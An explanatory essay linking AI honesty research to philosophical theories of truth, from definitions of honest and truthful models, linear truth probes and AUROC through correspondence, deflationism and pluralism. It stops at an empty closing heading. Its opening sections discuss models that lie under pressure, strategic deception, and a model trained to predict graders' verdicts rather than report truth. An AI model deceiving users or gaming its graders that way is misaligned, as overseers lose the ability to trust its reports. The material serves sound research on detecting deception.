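# Does honest AI need one concept of truth or many?

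## Why a single signal for honesty is wanted

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models, and part of what they write is false. Often the model is simply mistaken. In other cases it answers a neutral question correctly but gives a wrong answer when a user or an instruction pushes it that way, and people call this lying. The text alone may not show which has happened, so some researchers look inside the model. They record the numbers it computes while processing a sentence and search them for a signal that marks the sentence as true or false.

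A single signal that worked the same way for chemistry, tax law and ethics would be the most useful. However, several studies have found signals of truth that differ from task to task. Philosophers have argued for far longer over a similar question, whether a correct sum, a correct report about a city and a correct moral judgement are all true in the same way. The two disputes can be related only once it is clear what honesty means for a machine and what a signal inside one would be.

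### Honest, truthful, accurate

*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, defines three properties by comparing what a system states, what it believes and what is true. A system is honest if it states only what it believes. It is truthful if it states only, or almost only, what is true. It is accurate (the paper's word is "undeluded") if its beliefs are true.

The capital of Australia is Canberra, so a model whose settled answer is Canberra is accurate on this point, whatever it tells a particular user. A model that tells the user "Canberra" is truthful, even if its settled answer is Sydney and it said "Canberra" to mislead. A model that says "Sydney" is honest, though wrong, if Sydney is its settled answer.

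An honest and accurate system will also be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. But a truthful system is not necessarily honest, since a long record of true statements may reflect only wide knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) criticizes many tests presented as measures of honesty for actually measuring accuracy, so that a model can appear more honest just because it knows more.

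From here on, a lie is a statement that the speaker asserts while believing it false. Ren and colleagues add that the speaker must intend the hearer to accept the statement as true. *Truthful AI* leaves out belief, because it was unclear whether the AI systems of its day had any, and counts a false statement as a lie if it was strongly selected for the speaker's benefit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, worry most about strategic deception, the systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. The first definition suits a truth signal best, because such a signal could be evidence of whether a model believes a sentence is false but would be unlikely to reveal the model's goals.

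"Belief" here has a modest sense that doesn't require anything like a human inner life. Ren and colleagues define it as the answer a model gives consistently across related questions when nothing pressures it to say otherwise. More generally, Smith and colleagues say a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts what it does.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Developers could try to train for honesty directly by rewarding true answers and penalising false ones. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain why this may not produce an honest model. Suppose engineers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, and their labels are always right. The model could then earn full reward either by reporting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say about it. These two policies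 give different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot, which is the code people most want help with.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour any of several equally capable systems may produce one that predicts the graders' verdicts instead of an honest one. The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour. It does not rule out methods that use the model's internals, and they suggest trying feedback from such methods.

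Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want a detector that could also raise an alarm during safety tests or after release, since a capable enough deceiver might behave just as an honest model does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already defines dishonesty as asserting something contrary to what the system internally takes to be true, whereas a system that has formed an inaccurate assessment is merely incompetent. This definition can be applied only where researchers can tell what the system takes to be true.

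### From text to activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Orleans" takes in information from "New", and the list for "in" from every word before it. A small neural network then reworks each list separately. Each layer adds its output to what the earlier layers produced, so each list is a running sum. The model uses the final list for the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The model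 then adds a likely token to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model has computed at one layer for one piece of text. Researchers treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses a Llama model with 8,192 dimensions for its main experiments. Many studies take the activation at a statement's last token because, as *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, an earlier paper by Herrmann and Levinstein, explains, information flows only forwards. In "The earth is round", the activation for "The" can't contain anything about roundness, but the activation for "round" has received information from every earlier word, so it is a sensible place to look for any verdict the model may have computed on the whole sentence. Other studies average the activations over several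 tokens.

A model first learns to predict text and then, in post-training, to give the kind of answers people rate highly. Nobody deliberately builds in a truth signal, so if the model's activations separate true sentences from false ones, they do so because the distinction helped with one of those tasks.

### Reading a direction

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes an activation as input rather than the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. To train a probe for truth, researchers run many statements labeled true or false through the model, record the activations, and adjust the probe until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

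The usual kind is linear. It computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single fixed number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight and adds up the results. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false".

Suppose a linear probe on two-dimensional activations has weights w = (1, 1) and bias b = 1. A true statement about a city, with its activation at (2, 1), scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and a false one at (−1, −2) scores −1 − 2 + 1 = −2. Moving the first point to (5, −2) leaves its score at 4, because the move is at right angles to w. As *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out, a linear probe responds only to the component of the activation that lies along w. Researchers call w a truth direction when true and false statements separate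 along it.

To grade a probe they commonly use AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is worse than the idea. Draw one true and one false statement at random; the AUROC is the chance that the true one gets the higher score. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives the formula with ties counted as half, writing S⁺ for the score of a random positive example (here, a true statement) and S⁻ for that of a random negative one:

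AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

If two true statements score 4 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and −2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. Below 0.5, false statements tend to score higher than true ones. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a guide for clinicians, treats such a value as a sign that someone has set the test's direction backwards. For a truth probe, it can also mean that the model's own signal has flipped.

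AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so b, which shifts every score by the same amount, has no effect on it. A probe can therefore keep a high AUROC on new material even when its old cut-off between "true" and "false" no longer works there. This is a problem for an alarm, which needs a working cut-off.

### The hope, and what it rests on

The plan is to train a probe on statements people can check and then use it on ones they can't. Researchers collect statements that they can label confidently and that the model can be expected to know, such as facts about cities or chemical elements. They find the direction in the model's activations that separates the true statements from the false ones. Then they apply the probe to a claim about a subtle fault in code, or to a forecast that no one can yet check. If the model asserts a sentence and the probe marks it as false, that is evidence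 of a lie. If the sentence is false and the probe marks it as true, the model is more likely mistaken than lying.

The training material always comes from settled knowledge. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* lists sentences that could not go into it, including the claims that a minimum wage of $15 an hour would raise unemployment, that ambition drove Caesar to invade Gaul, and that we are morally responsible for our choices. A reading of the model would be useful for these same sentences.

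So the plan depends on transfer, meaning how well a probe trained on one set of examples works on another. Transfer can fail because the probe learned to detect something other than truth. On a list of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that are commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by the scientific community. A probe that detected any of these properties instead would pass every test drawn from the same list. More varied examples rule out some of these alternatives, but ruling out all of them is hard because the examples need reliable labels.

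Transfer can also fail when the probe has found a real signal. The model may represent truth differently across subjects, which researchers call domains, or across tasks, such as judging a statement, recalling an answer or working out a sum. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that correct sums have activations at (2, −2) and incorrect ones at (−2, 2). The model separates them perfectly, but the probe trained on cities gives both a score of 1, so it classifies every sum as true and has an AUROC of 0.5.

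The problem is easy to fix for sums, because anyone can list right and wrong ones and train a second probe, with w = (1, −1), that sorts them without error. No such list exists for the effects of a minimum wage or for code the engineer does not understand. People have little need for a probe on subjects where they can make such a list, so a signal that changes with the subject fails on the subjects where they need it.

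Smith and colleagues argue that a lie detector will generalise beyond its training examples only if, at some level, consistent mechanisms operate whenever a model lies. They treat whether this is so as an empirical question. Herrmann and Levinstein make a related demand, that the representation of truth and the way of decoding it should be the same across domains. They call this uniformity and list it with accuracy, coherence and use among the marks of a belief-like representation. They allow that a changing signal could still be readable if researchers had a theory for predicting where to find it in each new kind of sentence, so the problem is unpredictable change.

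### Three things called truth

Does the evidence that truth directions vary with the task rule out a general honesty detector, or only a simple version of one? And does philosophy give any reason to expect one direction or several? Ying and colleagues note that some researchers describe their results in nearly philosophical terms, as showing that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". That phrase conflates three things.

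"Truth" can refer to three things here. The first is the property of being true, which "snow is white" has and "snow is green" lacks. Philosophers dispute whether this is a single property and whether it has a nature to investigate. The second is the concept of truth, which a person grasps in understanding the word "true". Someone can have the concept without any view about the property, since it may be enough to see that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. *Truthful AI* adopts this minimal view to avoid the philosophical dispute. The third is a model's internal representation of truth, which Herrmann and Levinstein take to be a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags in working out what to write. Finding a direction in the model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones is weaker evidence of this mechanism than it may seem, because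 that direction may play no part in the output. Even if a model does tag sentences, the tags record what it takes to be true, which may be wrong.

A single word or concept can cover more than one kind of thing, and the number of tests used to identify those things can differ again. "Jade" is one word, and most people who use it have a single concept, but it covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The number of tests a jeweller uses to identify jade depends on the instruments available and on which stones customers usually bring in. Similarly, a proof that truth is one property would not show that a language model marks it with one direction, and finding two directions would not show that there are two ways of being true, without a further premise about how models come to represent things.

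## Theories of truth: one property, several, or nothing to analyse

"The ladder is in the garage", "speeding is illegal" and "seven plus five is twelve" can all be true. Philosophers have long asked what makes each one true, and they disagree about whether it is the same thing every time. Anyone who argues that truth is one property, and that a language model should therefore have one internal signal for it, is starting from a disputed premise.

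The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) distinguishes four theses about truth properties, where a truth property is any property that amounts to a way of being true.

- Strong monism: there is exactly one truth property, and all true sentences have it.
- Moderate monism: there is one truth property that all true sentences have.
- Moderate pluralism: there is more than one truth property, and all true sentences share at least one of them.
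- Strong pluralism: there is more than one truth property, and all true sentences share none of them.

Only two of the six pairs of theses are compatible. Moderate monism requires a truth property that every truth has, but leaves open whether there are other truth properties. If there are none, strong monism also holds. If there are some, moderate pluralism also holds, so a moderate monist and a moderate pluralist may have the same view under different names. The other four pairs conflict because strong monism allows only one truth property, which excludes both kinds of pluralism, and strong pluralism excludes the shared property that the other three theses require.

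Suppose statements about ladders are true by matching the world and statements about speeding are true by fitting the law. If those are the only truth properties, strong pluralism is correct. Moderate pluralism is correct if both kinds of statement also share a further property that counts as truth, and much of the debate is about which properties count.

### The scope problem

On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches the facts. "The ladder is in the garage" is true because the ladder is there. This seems right for ladders, perhaps because ladders affect us: light from them reaches our eyes, and we bump into them. The American philosopher Michael Lynch makes such contact a condition of correspondence. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a slogan from his book *Truth as One and Many*: "if we are to correspond, we must respond". Numbers fail this condition.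 Ulatowski (2024), in *Intralinguistic Motivation for Pluralism about Truth*, recounts that Lynch thinks it beyond dispute that two and two are four, but can't see how a thought could be in causal contact with a number. Jokes raise a different difficulty. Most people agree that it is true that some joke is funny, but Crispin Wright (2013), in *A Plurality of Pluralisms*, doesn't think this should commit them to comic facts "out there" for their sense of humour to match.

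On a coherence theory, a statement is true if it fits into a suitable system of statements. "Speeding is illegal" fits a body of law, "seven plus five is twelve" fits the rules of arithmetic, and it is hard to see what else they would need to be true. But a detailed, consistent description of a garage can still be false, for example if it includes a ladder that is in the shed.

Whatever substantial property a theory identifies with truth, some statements seem to be true without having it. Lynch calls this the scope problem in *Three Forms of Pluralism about Truth*. One response is to keep the theory and deny that those statements are true. Some philosophers hold, for example, that moral sentences only express attitudes, or that they are all false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* explains that this is uncomfortable because moral sentences behave just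 like other statements. People negate them, put them after "if", and say things like "I used to think eating meat was wrong, but I was mistaken".

Pluralists respond that each traditional theory is right about part of what we say. Wright suspects that the old debate made no progress because correspondence theorists, coherence theorists and pragmatists were each thinking of different examples and then generalising too far. This diagnosis is attractive, but the scope problem is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. The problem depends on how plausible the existing theories look in various subjects, so it might mean only that nobody has found the right general theory yet, or that there is nothing for a theory to find.

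### Deflationism

Deflationists think everything there is to know about truth is in the schema

"p" is true if and only if p

where any statement can take the place of p. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and "speeding is illegal" is true if and only if speeding is illegal. Calling a statement true is then just another way of making it, so why do languages have the word at all? Dodd, in *Deflationism trumps pluralism!*, answers that it lets people endorse what they can't spell out. Someone who missed the end of a lecture can still say "what Wittgenstein just said is true", and an admirer can say "everything Wittgenstein said is true" without reciting the collected works. The schema is enough to explain how this is possible. If Wittgenstein's remark was that the world is everything that is the case, then to call the remark true is to say, indirectly, that the world is everything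 that is the case.

Deflationists usually contrast truth with water. People could use the word "water" long before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, a hidden nature that nobody could have learned from the concept. On the deflationary view, truth has no such hidden nature, and anyone who understands the schema already understands all there is to truth. The scope problem then disappears, because the schema works equally well for claims about ladders, laws and jokes.

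Deflationists can accept that truth is a property. Dodd, for example, is a monist who thinks all truths share one very thin property. He regards this as the default view because it assumes the least, and thinks pluralists must show that it leaves something out.

Paul Horwich's version does seem to leave something out. He takes the theory of truth to be the endless list of the schema's instances, apart from those that lead to paradox. A list of instances never entails a generalisation, so this theory has trouble explaining why anyone accepts "everything Wittgenstein said is true". Dodd therefore prefers a single general principle, which he takes from Wolfgang Künne. On this principle, a proposition (what a sentence states) is true if and only if, for some way things may be said to be, it is the proposition that things are that way, and things are that way. This covers every case without giving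 truth a hidden nature.

Wright (2001) raises a deeper challenge in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, arguing that the schema itself commits deflationists to more than they admit. He argues that "true" does not just record that a statement has warrant, meaning good enough grounds to assert it. By the schema, a warrant for asserting that there is life on Mars is also a warrant for calling that statement true, and the reverse. But the schema also implies that "there is no life on Mars" is true exactly when "there is life on Mars" is not true. Warrant does not work like that, because neither statement has warrant if the evidence is neutral. A statement can therefore succeed or fail in a way that is different from having or lacking good grounds, and Wright thinks this success must consist in something.

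The obvious deflationary answer is that the statement succeeds if there is life on Mars. Wright objects that nobody can understand this answer without already grasping the difference between there being life on Mars and there being good grounds for thinking so, which is what the answer was supposed to explain. A deflationist might fairly ask why grasping that difference requires a theory of truth rather than just an understanding of life, Mars and evidence. Wright's argument hasn't ended the dispute, but his pluralism depends on it, because truth can't consist in different things in different subjects if it never consists in anything.

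### Wright: one concept, several properties

Wright first characterises the concept of truth by a list of "platitudes", principles that it seems we can establish just by reflecting on the concept. To assert something is to present it as true. If a statement can be true, so can its negation. A true statement "tells it like it is". People may have no reason to believe something true, or have good reason to believe something false. A statement that is ever true is always true, and truth doesn't come in degrees.

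According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright counts any expression that obeys the schema and the basic platitudes about assertion and logic as a minimal truth predicate. This standard is easy to meet, and talk about comedy or morals meets it as easily as talk about chemistry. In some subjects the predicate may also obey stronger principles, such as that a truth can lie beyond all possible evidence, and these help to show which property makes statements true in that subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one tests a candidate property by putting its name in place of "true" throughout the platitudes and checking that they still hold. Correspondence satisfies the platitude about evidence, for example, because a statement may correspond to the facts when nobody has reason to believe it.

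Correspondence may pass the test for statements about ladders. For statements about comedy, Wright proposes superassertibility, which others call superwarrant. A statement is superassertible if people have, or could get, a warrant for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and new information. This is much more demanding than ordinary warrant, which new evidence may overturn, but it still depends on evidence rather than on matching an independent fact.

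Wright's argument that superassertibility can behave like truth in comedy needs two premises. The first is that comic truths are never completely hidden, so if a joke is funny, a well-placed judge could know it. The second is that whatever someone can know is superassertible, because knowledge needs reasons that hold up. So if a joke is funny, the claim that it is funny is superassertible. Now suppose that this claim is superassertible but the joke isn't funny. Then "the joke isn't funny" is itself a comic truth, so someone could know it, and it is superassertible too. But two contradictory claims can't both have warrants that survive all further inquiry. Anyone who grants that the claim is superassertible must therefore reject its denial, and superassertibility obeys the schema in comedy.

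The same argument fails wherever truths can be completely hidden. A claim about the population of Tennessee in 5000 BC might be true though no evidence for it survives, and Wright agrees that statements about the past are among the hardest cases for views that tie truth to evidence. He thinks moral truth could plausibly be superassertibility. But that depends on whether moral truths can be hidden from everyone, and some moral realists would say they can.

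It is hard to tell which of the four theses Wright holds, because he allows that all truths share at least the property of falling under the concept of truth. If a property this thin counts as a truth property, he is both a moderate pluralist and a moderate monist. If it doesn't, he seems to be a strong pluralist, which fits the usual description of his view as "one concept, many properties", with no truth property that all truths share.

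### Lynch: a role and what fills it

Lynch objects that, on Wright's account, "true" works like "the color of the sky at noon", a description that picks out different colours in different conditions. He finds this hard to believe because he seems to be talking about the same property when he calls moral and mathematical claims true. He also thinks the view is too close to deflationism, because the only property all truths share on this view explains nothing.

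Lynch's alternative borrows from functionalism in the philosophy of mind, which defines a mental state such as pain by what it does. Different physical states may play the same role in different creatures. Lynch treats our ordinary beliefs about truth as a description of a role, which he calls the truth role. A property that fits the description in some subject is a realiser of the role there. The realiser might be correspondence for claims about ladders and coherence with a moral theory for moral claims.

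To state the job description without using the word "true", Lynch used a technique named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He collected the platitudes about truth, kept the essential ones, and joined them into one long sentence. He then replaced "true" and closely related terms with blanks, using the same blank each time for the same term, and put "there is a property such that" in front. With only three platitudes, the result would be roughly this: there is a property such that to assert something is to present it as having the property, the negation of anything that has the property lacks it, and, other things being equal, it is good to believe what has the property. A statement is true if and only if it has a property that fills the blank left by "true".

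This leaves open which property truth is. It could be whichever property plays the truth role in each subject area, which is how Lynch reads Wright. Lynch instead identified truth with the property of having some property that plays that role. Every true claim has this property, whichever property plays the role in its subject area, so Lynch can say that truth is one and that there are many ways of being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this makes his theory look more like monism than pluralism.

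One problem with the theory is that collecting the right platitudes involves judging that they are true, which seems to require already knowing what truth is. Lynch answers that every definition of this kind has the same problem. A more damaging worry is that the property of having a property that does the job may not itself do the job, just as having a key that opens the door does not itself open the door. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that Lynch came to accept this objection. In 2009 he proposed that truth is the property that has the features in the job description essentially, and that correspondence or superassertibility "manifests" truth by including those features among its own, much as being red includes being coloured. Wright then asked whether being manifested in correspondence is one of truth's essential features. If it is, correspondence could manifest truth only by being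 manifested in itself.

In *Pluralism and the Absence of Truth* (2014), Wyatt uses the same ideas to reach a more drastic conclusion, that the property of truth doesn't exist. On this view, there are many truth-like properties that theorists should investigate, but none of them is truth. Lynch had warned of a similar possibility, quoting Nietzsche's remark that if there are many kinds of truth then there is no truth.

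### Sher: many forms of correspondence

Gila Sher applies the correspondence theory to every subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she thinks truth always consists in a systematic relation between statements and the world, but that the relation takes different forms. For a physical statement, it connects the statement's content with the physical structure of the world. For a logical truth, it connects the sentence's logical structure with the world's formal structure. For a moral statement, it connects the moral content with something like the psychological or social structure of the world. She is a moderate pluralist because the forms differ but are all correspondence.

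Sher looks at the parts of a sentence rather than assigning the whole sentence to one subject. "Some humans are vain" involves a logical factor ("some"), a biological one ("humans"), and both a psychological and a normative one ("vain"). "Some humans are disadvantaged" has the same logical and biological factors, but "disadvantaged" adds a normative factor and perhaps an economic one. "Some humans are disadvantaged and vain" combines all of these, and on her view it is true in a different way from either of the shorter sentences. This approach helps with sentences that mix subjects, which are a problem for theories that assign one truth property to each subject. But it produces so many ways of being true that they are hard to tell apart from differences in what the sentences are about.

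### Differences in truth or differences in things?

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked what evidence there could be that truth itself varies. He suggested treating the difference between true logical laws and true confessions as "a difference merely between logical ...". Mark Sainsbury made the same point against Wright in 1996. He allowed that it may be one thing for "this tree is an oak" to be true, another for "burning live cats is cruel" and another for "Buster Keaton is funnier than Charlie Chaplin", but argued that the differences between trees, cruelty and humour explain this better than differences in truth would. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares truth to scoring a goal in football. A player can score from a corner kick or off an opponent's foot, but this hardly makes scoring a goal more than one property.

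Dodd applies the objection to the signs that Wright uses to tell truth properties apart. Some truths about the physical world may lie beyond all evidence, while truths about what is funny do not. If two people disagree about whether heat is molecular motion, one of them must have made a cognitive mistake, but two people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without either making one. The nature of heat helps to explain a great deal besides people's attitudes to heat, whereas it is doubtful that a joke's funniness explains much besides people's reactions to it. Dodd thinks a deflationist can accept Wright's insights here without his pluralism, because if some truths lie beyond all evidence and others don't, that is due to a difference in the kinds of facts involved.

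In *Response to Commentators*, Wright (1996) concedes a good deal. He says he never meant that "true" has several meanings. There is one concept, which can be realised in different ways, much as the existence of a number may consist in something different from the existence of a table. He even agrees with Philip Pettit that there is only one sort of truth and that the differences in what it involves come from differences in subject matter. He objects only to Pettit calling this monism, since nobody who knew that jade can be either of two minerals would call that a monistic view of jade.

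Quine could still ask why, if subject matter explains the differences, we should add that truth is realised differently. Another passage in Wright's reply makes this harder for him to answer. Some deflationists say that truths have nothing in common, because each is true for its own reason. Wright responds that fulfilling one's educational potential takes different things in different people and may still be a single property. Truths about heat and humour could likewise share a single property of truth, even though different things make them true.

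The Stanford Encyclopedia, in its 2018 revision, judged that pluralists had yet to answer the objection adequately. To answer it, they would have to find something that truth explains but that the schema and ordinary facts about trees and jokes together do not. Lynch thinks truth is needed to explain why some beliefs are correct and others are not, and how minds represent the world. If he is right, correspondence and coherence might explain these things in different ways, and pluralists would have a real difference in truth to describe. If the schema and the ordinary facts are enough, the scope problem gives no reason to be a pluralist.

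Misak (2026) offers another explanation of why there can seem to be many kinds of truth, drawing on the pragmatist tradition, which ties truth to belief and inquiry. Misak argues that the variety lies in our practices of securing truth. A chemist and a judge establish things in very different ways, and it is easy to mistake this for a difference in the kind of truth they establish. Misak still calls her view a kind of pluralism, because it concerns how people can aim at truth in many contexts.

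Ulatowski tries to answer the Quine-Sainsbury objection by comparing truths within a single subject, but his examples aren't convincing. "Ted Bundy violated the law" and "Martin Luther King, Jr violated the law" are both legal truths, but Ulatowski thinks they are true in different ways, because Bundy murdered women and King protested peacefully against unjust laws. He says the same of "stealing candy is wrong" and "stealing the Mona Lisa is wrong". Bundy and King differ because murder differs from peaceful protest, and the thefts differ in what was stolen, so Quine's reply still applies. Ulatowski's better argument starts from how people talk about truth.

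### Does the word "true" vary in meaning?

In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss asked people who were not philosophers what all true things have in common. By Ulatowski's account, he found at least thirteen kinds of answer. Only 7% of participants said "agreement with reality" and 5% "agreement with fact". When Næss showed people one another's answers, they criticised or rejected 77% of them and accepted 14.5%. Ulatowski concludes that there is no single ordinary notion of truth, even among people talking about the same subject, and that deflationism therefore misses something.

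The results cast doubt on theories that rely on what everyone supposedly believes about truth. *Truth in English and elsewhere* (2018) defends functionalism but argues that the view's most serious problem is Lynch's lack of empirical evidence for his claims about ordinary thought. But Næss asked participants to define truth, and people who use a word in the same way, such as "game", can define it very differently. Næss also found that people were much more likely to accept an instance of the schema than either of the definitions in terms of agreement. This seems to support deflationism, though opinion on the schema's general form was divided.

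Some philosophers think that "true" has more than one meaning. Max Kölbel's evidence is that many people would answer "that's true" to the remark that Chaplin is funny, yet would also say that claims about what is funny can't be true or false. He infers that the word has a thin sense that applies to any statement and a more substantial one reserved for factual statements. Mankowitz (2024), who looks at how people use the word rather than how they define it, replies in *One “True” Meaning* that people make these two statements in different conversations, and the context may have changed.

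Linguists have stricter tests for ambiguity. "That is a bank, but it isn't a bank" can make sense if the speaker means a financial institution and not a riverbank, whereas "'Chaplin is funny' is true, but it is also not true" sounds like a contradiction. Ambiguous words also sound odd when a single use has to have two meanings, as in "ATM machines are found in banks, and water voles are too". "That Chaplin is funny and that Chaplin died in 1977 are true" doesn't sound odd in this way, though Mankowitz acknowledges that this test can miss very closely related meanings. She adds that people usually have to choose a meaning when they interpret an ambiguous word, but nobody seems to do so when moving from "it's true that dogs are mammals" to "it's true that corndogs are tasty".

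"True" might instead depend on context, as "I" does. "I am a philosopher" is true when a philosopher says it and false when a plumber does. Mankowitz finds no convincing example of "true" varying in this way in ordinary talk. She is more open to the possibility in sentences such as "this sentence is not true", where people's sense of what words mean may be unreliable.

The most direct experiment she discusses is by Kevin Reuter and Georg Brun, who gave each of their stories to 100 people. In one, Robert says that Jill is at a party, because she told him she would go. She has changed her plans and isn't there. Asked whether his answer was true or false, 59.6% said "true". In another version, Jill told Robert she would stay away, but he has forgotten this and says she is at the party. She has gone after all, so he is right by luck, and 65.2% said "true". A second pair of stories, about a Rolex,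 also divided people. Reuter and Brun suggested that "true" might be ambiguous, with some people using it to mean agreement with reality and others agreement with the speaker's other beliefs.

Mankowitz doesn't think the results support this. Only the 65.2% was statistically distinguishable from an even split, and only marginally. Confusion about the task could also produce divided answers, since some people may have been judging whether Robert was sincere. She suggests a better experiment would have a character say something that makes sense only if "true" has two meanings, and ask people how natural it sounds.

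She concludes that there is no evidence that "true" changes its meaning from one ordinary subject to another, and that such evidence is unlikely to appear. This counts against pluralists who believe in several concepts of truth, because several concepts should produce several meanings. It does not undermine the views of Wright or Lynch, who both hold that there is one concept but that the property behind it, or the way that property is realised, varies.

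## Arguments that many truths still need something in common

Strong pluralists can accept that people have a single concept of truth, but they deny that all truths share a truth property. "Killing innocent people is wrong" might be true by fitting the best moral theory and "7 + 5 = 12" by fitting the rules of arithmetic, with no further truth property that belongs to both. Critics point out that we join such claims with "and", argue from one to another, endorse many at once and hold them to the same standard. Each of these practices seems to require a truth property that covers every case. Gamester, in *Truth as None and Many*, thinks strong pluralists have been on the defensive ever since philosophers distinguished their view from moderate pluralism.

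### Joining claims from different subjects

The sentence "killing innocent people is wrong and 7 + 5 = 12" as a whole belongs neither to morals nor to arithmetic, so neither subject's way of being true seems right for it. In 2000 the philosopher Christine Tappolet argued that it must be true in some further way. A conjunction is true if and only if the sentences it joins are true, so she inferred that both of those sentences must be true in this further way too. She then asked why we need any other ways of being true.

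Douglas Edwards replied in 2008 that the inference fails. A conjunction can be true in a way of its own because its conjuncts are true in theirs, and this dependence runs in only one direction:

p ∧ q is true_k in virtue of p being true_i and q being true_j

Nothing here requires p or q to be true_k.

Lynch has a similar answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives compound sentences their own realisers of the truth role. A conjunction fills the role if both of its conjuncts have a realiser, and a disjunction does if at least one of its disjuncts has one. "If p then q" fills it if p lacks the realiser for its subject or q has one. A strong pluralist can drop Lynch's general truth property and say that a conjunction's truth just is having two conjuncts that are true in their own ways.

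Cotnoir (2009), in *Generic truth and mixed conjunctions*, asks what Edwards's true_k could be. Its definition has to cover every combination of subjects, because "this cat is wet and funny" may be true without joining a moral truth to an arithmetical one. So the first conjunct must be moral and true in the moral way, or arithmetical and true in the arithmetical way, and so on through all the subjects, and the same goes for the second conjunct. But every simple truth meets the condition on the first conjunct, so a general truth property has come in "through the 'back door'". The definition also covers only conjunctions of simple sentences. A conjunction that contains another conjunction needs a new truth property, and so on without end.

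Cotnoir doesn't think it matters much that we can define a property by listing the particular truth properties. Such a property doesn't make them redundant, just as the property of being an apple or a number doesn't remove the difference between apples and numbers. If he is right, mixed conjunctions are a problem for strong pluralists only if a property defined this way counts as a kind of truth.

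Another proposal borrows from many-valued logic, which allows more than two truth values. Strollo (2021) models a simple pluralism with three values, two for kinds of truth and one for falsehood. Suppose that correspondence to physical reality is the weightier kind of truth and has the value 2, coherence with a body of law has the value 1, and falsehood has the value 0. A conjunction takes the lowest value among its parts and a disjunction the highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the examples "heat is mean molecular kinetic energy", which gets 2, and "manslaughter is a felony", which gets 1:

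heat ∧ manslaughter: min(2, 1) = 1

heat ∨ manslaughter: max(2, 1) = 2

The conjunction is therefore true in the legal way, and the disjunction is true in the physical way. If manslaughter were not a felony, the conjunction would drop to 0 and the disjunction would stay at 2, which is the correct result.

The arithmetic works, but it is hard to believe the values mean much. Half of the conjunction is about physics, yet physics contributes nothing to the way the conjunction is true. Negation is harder still, because the denial of a false legal claim should be true in the legal way, and the denial of a false physical claim in the physical way. Both false claims have the value 0, so the kind of truth their denials have can't be determined from that value.

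Cotnoir sketches a version without the ranking. A disjunction is true in whatever way its true part is, or in both ways if both parts are true. Since "p and q" is equivalent to "not (not-p or not-q)", a true conjunction is true in the ways both its conjuncts are and needs no third way. Our sentence about killing and sums would then be true in the arithmetical way, which is odd if being true in that way means fitting the rules of arithmetic.

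The puzzle of what makes a conjunction true is older than pluralism. Bertrand Russell and other logical atomists held that simple sentences are true by corresponding to simple facts, and their critics asked what fact a conjunction corresponds to, since there doesn't seem to be an extra, conjunctive fact. The right answer, which Wright gives and which seems natural for pluralists and monists alike, is that the conjunction is true because the first conjunct is true *and* the second conjunct is true. This uses "and" to explain "and", but if monists may do so, pluralists may too.

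Gamester goes further and argues that almost any substantial theory of truth does better if compound sentences are true in a different way from simple ones. Take the theory that every truth is knowable, and suppose that Caesar had an even number of hairs but nobody ever knows it. Then "Caesar had an even number of hairs and nobody knows it" is true. Yet nobody could know it, since knowing the first half would make the second half false. The theory therefore seems to imply that there are no unknown truths, a result known as Fitch's paradox. The contradiction disappears if the theory requires each half to be knowable but not the conjunction. So even a monist about simple sentences has a reason to accept a different kind of truth for conjunctions, and it would be strange to criticize pluralists for doing the same.

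Simple sentences that mix subjects are more awkward. "Causing pain is bad" involves the physical world, the mind and morals. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests classifying such a sentence by its predicate, so that "is bad" makes this a moral claim. But predicates can be mixed too. Gamester invents the word "haivil", meaning hairy and evil, and suggests that "this dog is haivil" is really a conjunction. That is plausible because he defined the word as one. It is less plausible for an ordinary word such as Sher's example "vain", which doesn't divide neatly into a description and a criticism. However, the problem here is how to sort sentences into subjects, and a shared truth property wouldn't solve it.

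### What a valid argument preserves

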